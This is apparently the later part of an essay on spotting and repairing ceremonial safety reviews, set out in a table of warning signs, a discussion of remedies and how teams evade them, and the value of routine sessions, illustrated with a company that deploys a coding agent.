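| Findings concern documents and not the system | The 327 corrective actions; the accident reports that Hutchinson and colleagues studied | People rely on the documents in an emergency | For each finding, ask what the agent or the staff can do differently once someone has corrected it |
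| The same scenarios and people recur | Groups that share blind spots repeat each other's mistakes | The main danger hasn't changed, and few people understand it | Have a newcomer write a scenario from the list of recent changes, and see whether it produces new findings |
| People prepare their answers beforehand | Norwegian companies buy procedures that satisfy auditors | The team has been collecting evidence, as it should | Ask a question that the prepared answer doesn't cover, and have the team open the log |
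| Completion is the only measure | AI ethics staff had trouble with goals that managers set in numbers | The programme is too new to have other results | Ask how many findings led to repairs that someone tested, and how long the repairs took |
| Actions close without a test | Allford names follow-up and closing of actions among the most problematic parts of auditing | Someone ran the test and forgot to record it | Pick closed actions at random and try to reproduce the original problem |
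| Sessions follow the launch decision | *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*; the fixed start date of Australia's insulation programme | The session concerns risks that arise during use | Ask what result would have stopped the launch, and whether anyone could still have stopped it that day |
| New incidents do not alter the library | Auditors neglected known problems that were getting worse | The library already covers them | Take three recent incidents and find the entry that would have led a facilitator to each |
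| Dissent is missing from the record | Provan and Rae on workers who hide incidents; HSSIB on silence | The note-taker left out disagreements to protect people | Compare what members wrote alone with the final record |

The evidence is strongest for findings about documents, because several groups of investigators reported the same thing in different industries. It is weakest for recurring scenarios and people, where it comes from experiments on how groups share errors rather than from observing review programmes. A long run of clean results is another sign, but interpreting it requires an estimate of how often serious flaws occur.

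Several signs together are more convincing than one, but only if they have different causes. Suppose a sign appears in 80% of ceremonial programmes and 40% of sound ones. Seeing it doubles the odds that a programme is ceremonial. Three such signs, if independent, multiply the odds by eight, which raises a 20% probability to 67%. But one careless note-taker could leave out dissent, omit the tests that closed the actions, and record only findings about documents. Those three signs would then be little more informative than one, and the probability should rise only to about 33%.

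The check on closed actions is probably the best place to start, because it tests the system directly. Suppose the coding-agent company has held reviews for a year and marked all 40 of its findings as closed. The head of engineering picks six at random and asks an engineer who didn't work on them to reproduce each problem. Two are still there. In one case, the infrastructure engineer had restricted the package server properly, but an update later restored the old settings. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate (the 95% confidence interval for the share of failed repairs is about 4% to 78%), but she now knows that "closed" doesn't reliably mean "repaired", and that the company should repeat some tests after every update.

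### Remedies and how people get round them

Requiring a set number of findings may not fix a programme that finds nothing. If each session has to produce three, the coding-agent team can report real problems such as an old telephone number, a missing signature and a spelling mistake in the plan, and still miss the open package server. If managers count only serious findings, teams have a reason to exaggerate. Rewards make this worse, and Allford notes that audit scoring often causes arguments because rewards for sites and individuals depend on it. A company can still count findings to learn about its programme, but it should avoid setting a target and should ask someone outside the team to confirm the serious ones.

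Surprise is another common remedy. One large company in Allford's survey of European operators gives only 24 hours' notice of an audit. This leaves less time to tidy up, but true surprise is hard to arrange. Provan and Rae mention roadside water repair crews whose own company's staff have to phone the supervisor to find them, so the crew always knows someone is coming. In an office, the first team to face a new scenario will probably describe it to the next team.

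A surprise session also leaves the team no time to gather logs and test results. The facilitator can solve both problems by announcing the date and the kinds of evidence required, then drawing the scenario on the day from everything that has changed since the last review. The team can't learn in advance which change she will draw, but it could prepare by testing every recent change, which the company would welcome.

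Outside reviewers notice things that insiders take for granted. Over half of the companies in Allford's survey used only their own employees from other sites as auditors. These auditors know where to look, but they may sympathise too much with the site or share its weaknesses. Reviewers from another organisation, however, come to depend on the company for fees, access or a future job, and could lose all three if they write a harsh report. Wassenaar suggests choosing auditors who neither advise the company nor took part in its earlier audits, though she concedes that this may be difficult in a country as small as New Zealand. It may be just as difficult in AI safety, where few people understand the most capable agents and many have worked for the same handful of companies.

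Appointing the reviewer for a fixed term would help, especially if the board made the choice and managers couldn't end the contract early. The reviewer would then have less to gain by pleasing the managers. But each new reviewer has to learn the system, and a team can easily mislead someone who doesn't yet know what to ask for. If the terms overlapped, the outgoing reviewer could tell the new one where the team's previous answers were weak.

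A company can also have reviewers compare documents with what people do. According to Wassenaar, *Audit masquerade* recommends that auditors do this by observing work and talking to groups of workers. People may behave better while someone is watching, but software logs also record what happens when nobody is watching. A reviewer of the coding agent could compare the list of approved connections with those the agent made last month. She should take her list of machines from the cloud provider's bill, since a machine the team forgot to monitor would have no log.

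If reviews become more demanding, teams will have more reason to avoid them. They might describe a deployment as low-risk, or divide a large trial into several small ones that fall below the threshold for review. New York's hiring law shows how hard this is to detect from outside. It is easier to detect inside a company, where someone can draw a few unreviewed deployments at random each quarter and check whether the reasons for exempting them are still true.

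None of these remedies helps much if people expect to suffer for reporting a problem. In *Now playing*, Dekker (2025) recommends curiosity and open conversation about the obstacles people face, and warns that confidence in incident-free records encourages people to conceal risks. His advice is sensible, but employees will judge it by what happens to the first person who follows it. If a finding delays a launch, the head of engineering could move the team's deadline so that the team doesn't have to work through the weekend because someone answered honestly.

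### What routine sessions are good for

Routine review sessions can be valuable even when they find nothing, because people who meet regularly learn whom to call and what their colleagues mean. In an emergency, the coding-agent team would lose time if the engineer said the agent was "contained", meaning that he had cut its internet connection, and the test lead thought he had stopped the agent. Some people would rather abolish ceremonial reviews and trust professionals to do their work, which would save time. Probably no one would miss the 26-page procedure that Provan and Rae mention for spraying weeds with a non-toxic product.

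The Manchester Arena study and CISA's first AI exercise provide only modest evidence for this benefit. Visible reviews can also protect a safety team's budget, as Meyer and Rowan's theory implies, and the team can spend some of that money on real tests.

Surgical checklists are a similar routine with better data. Members of the operating team check such things as the patient's identity and introduce themselves. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. In 2014 David Urbach and colleagues found that the rate at 101 Ontario hospitals fell only from 0.71% to 0.65% after they adopted checklists, a difference that could easily have been chance. Ontario's hospitals already had lower death rates, so there was less to improve, and neither study had a control group of hospitals randomly chosen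 to go without the checklist. The results still suggest that a routine can help in some places and make little difference in others, even when staff complete it almost every time.

Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* describes a survey of people who work with audits. Most thought that audits offered more than a site's own supported self-assessment, partly because auditors uncovered major hazards the site hadn't known about. Only about 30% agreed that a major accident after an audit would mean the audit had failed. The others have a point, since an auditor can examine only part of a site. But if no accident could ever count against an audit, nobody could use accidents to improve audits. A company can avoid this problem by writing down beforehand what kind of failure its routine sessions ought to catch.

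The head of engineering could keep a short monthly meeting where staff walk through a familiar scenario and newcomers meet the people on night duty. Before the next trial, she would still need to ask for the latest sandbox test.
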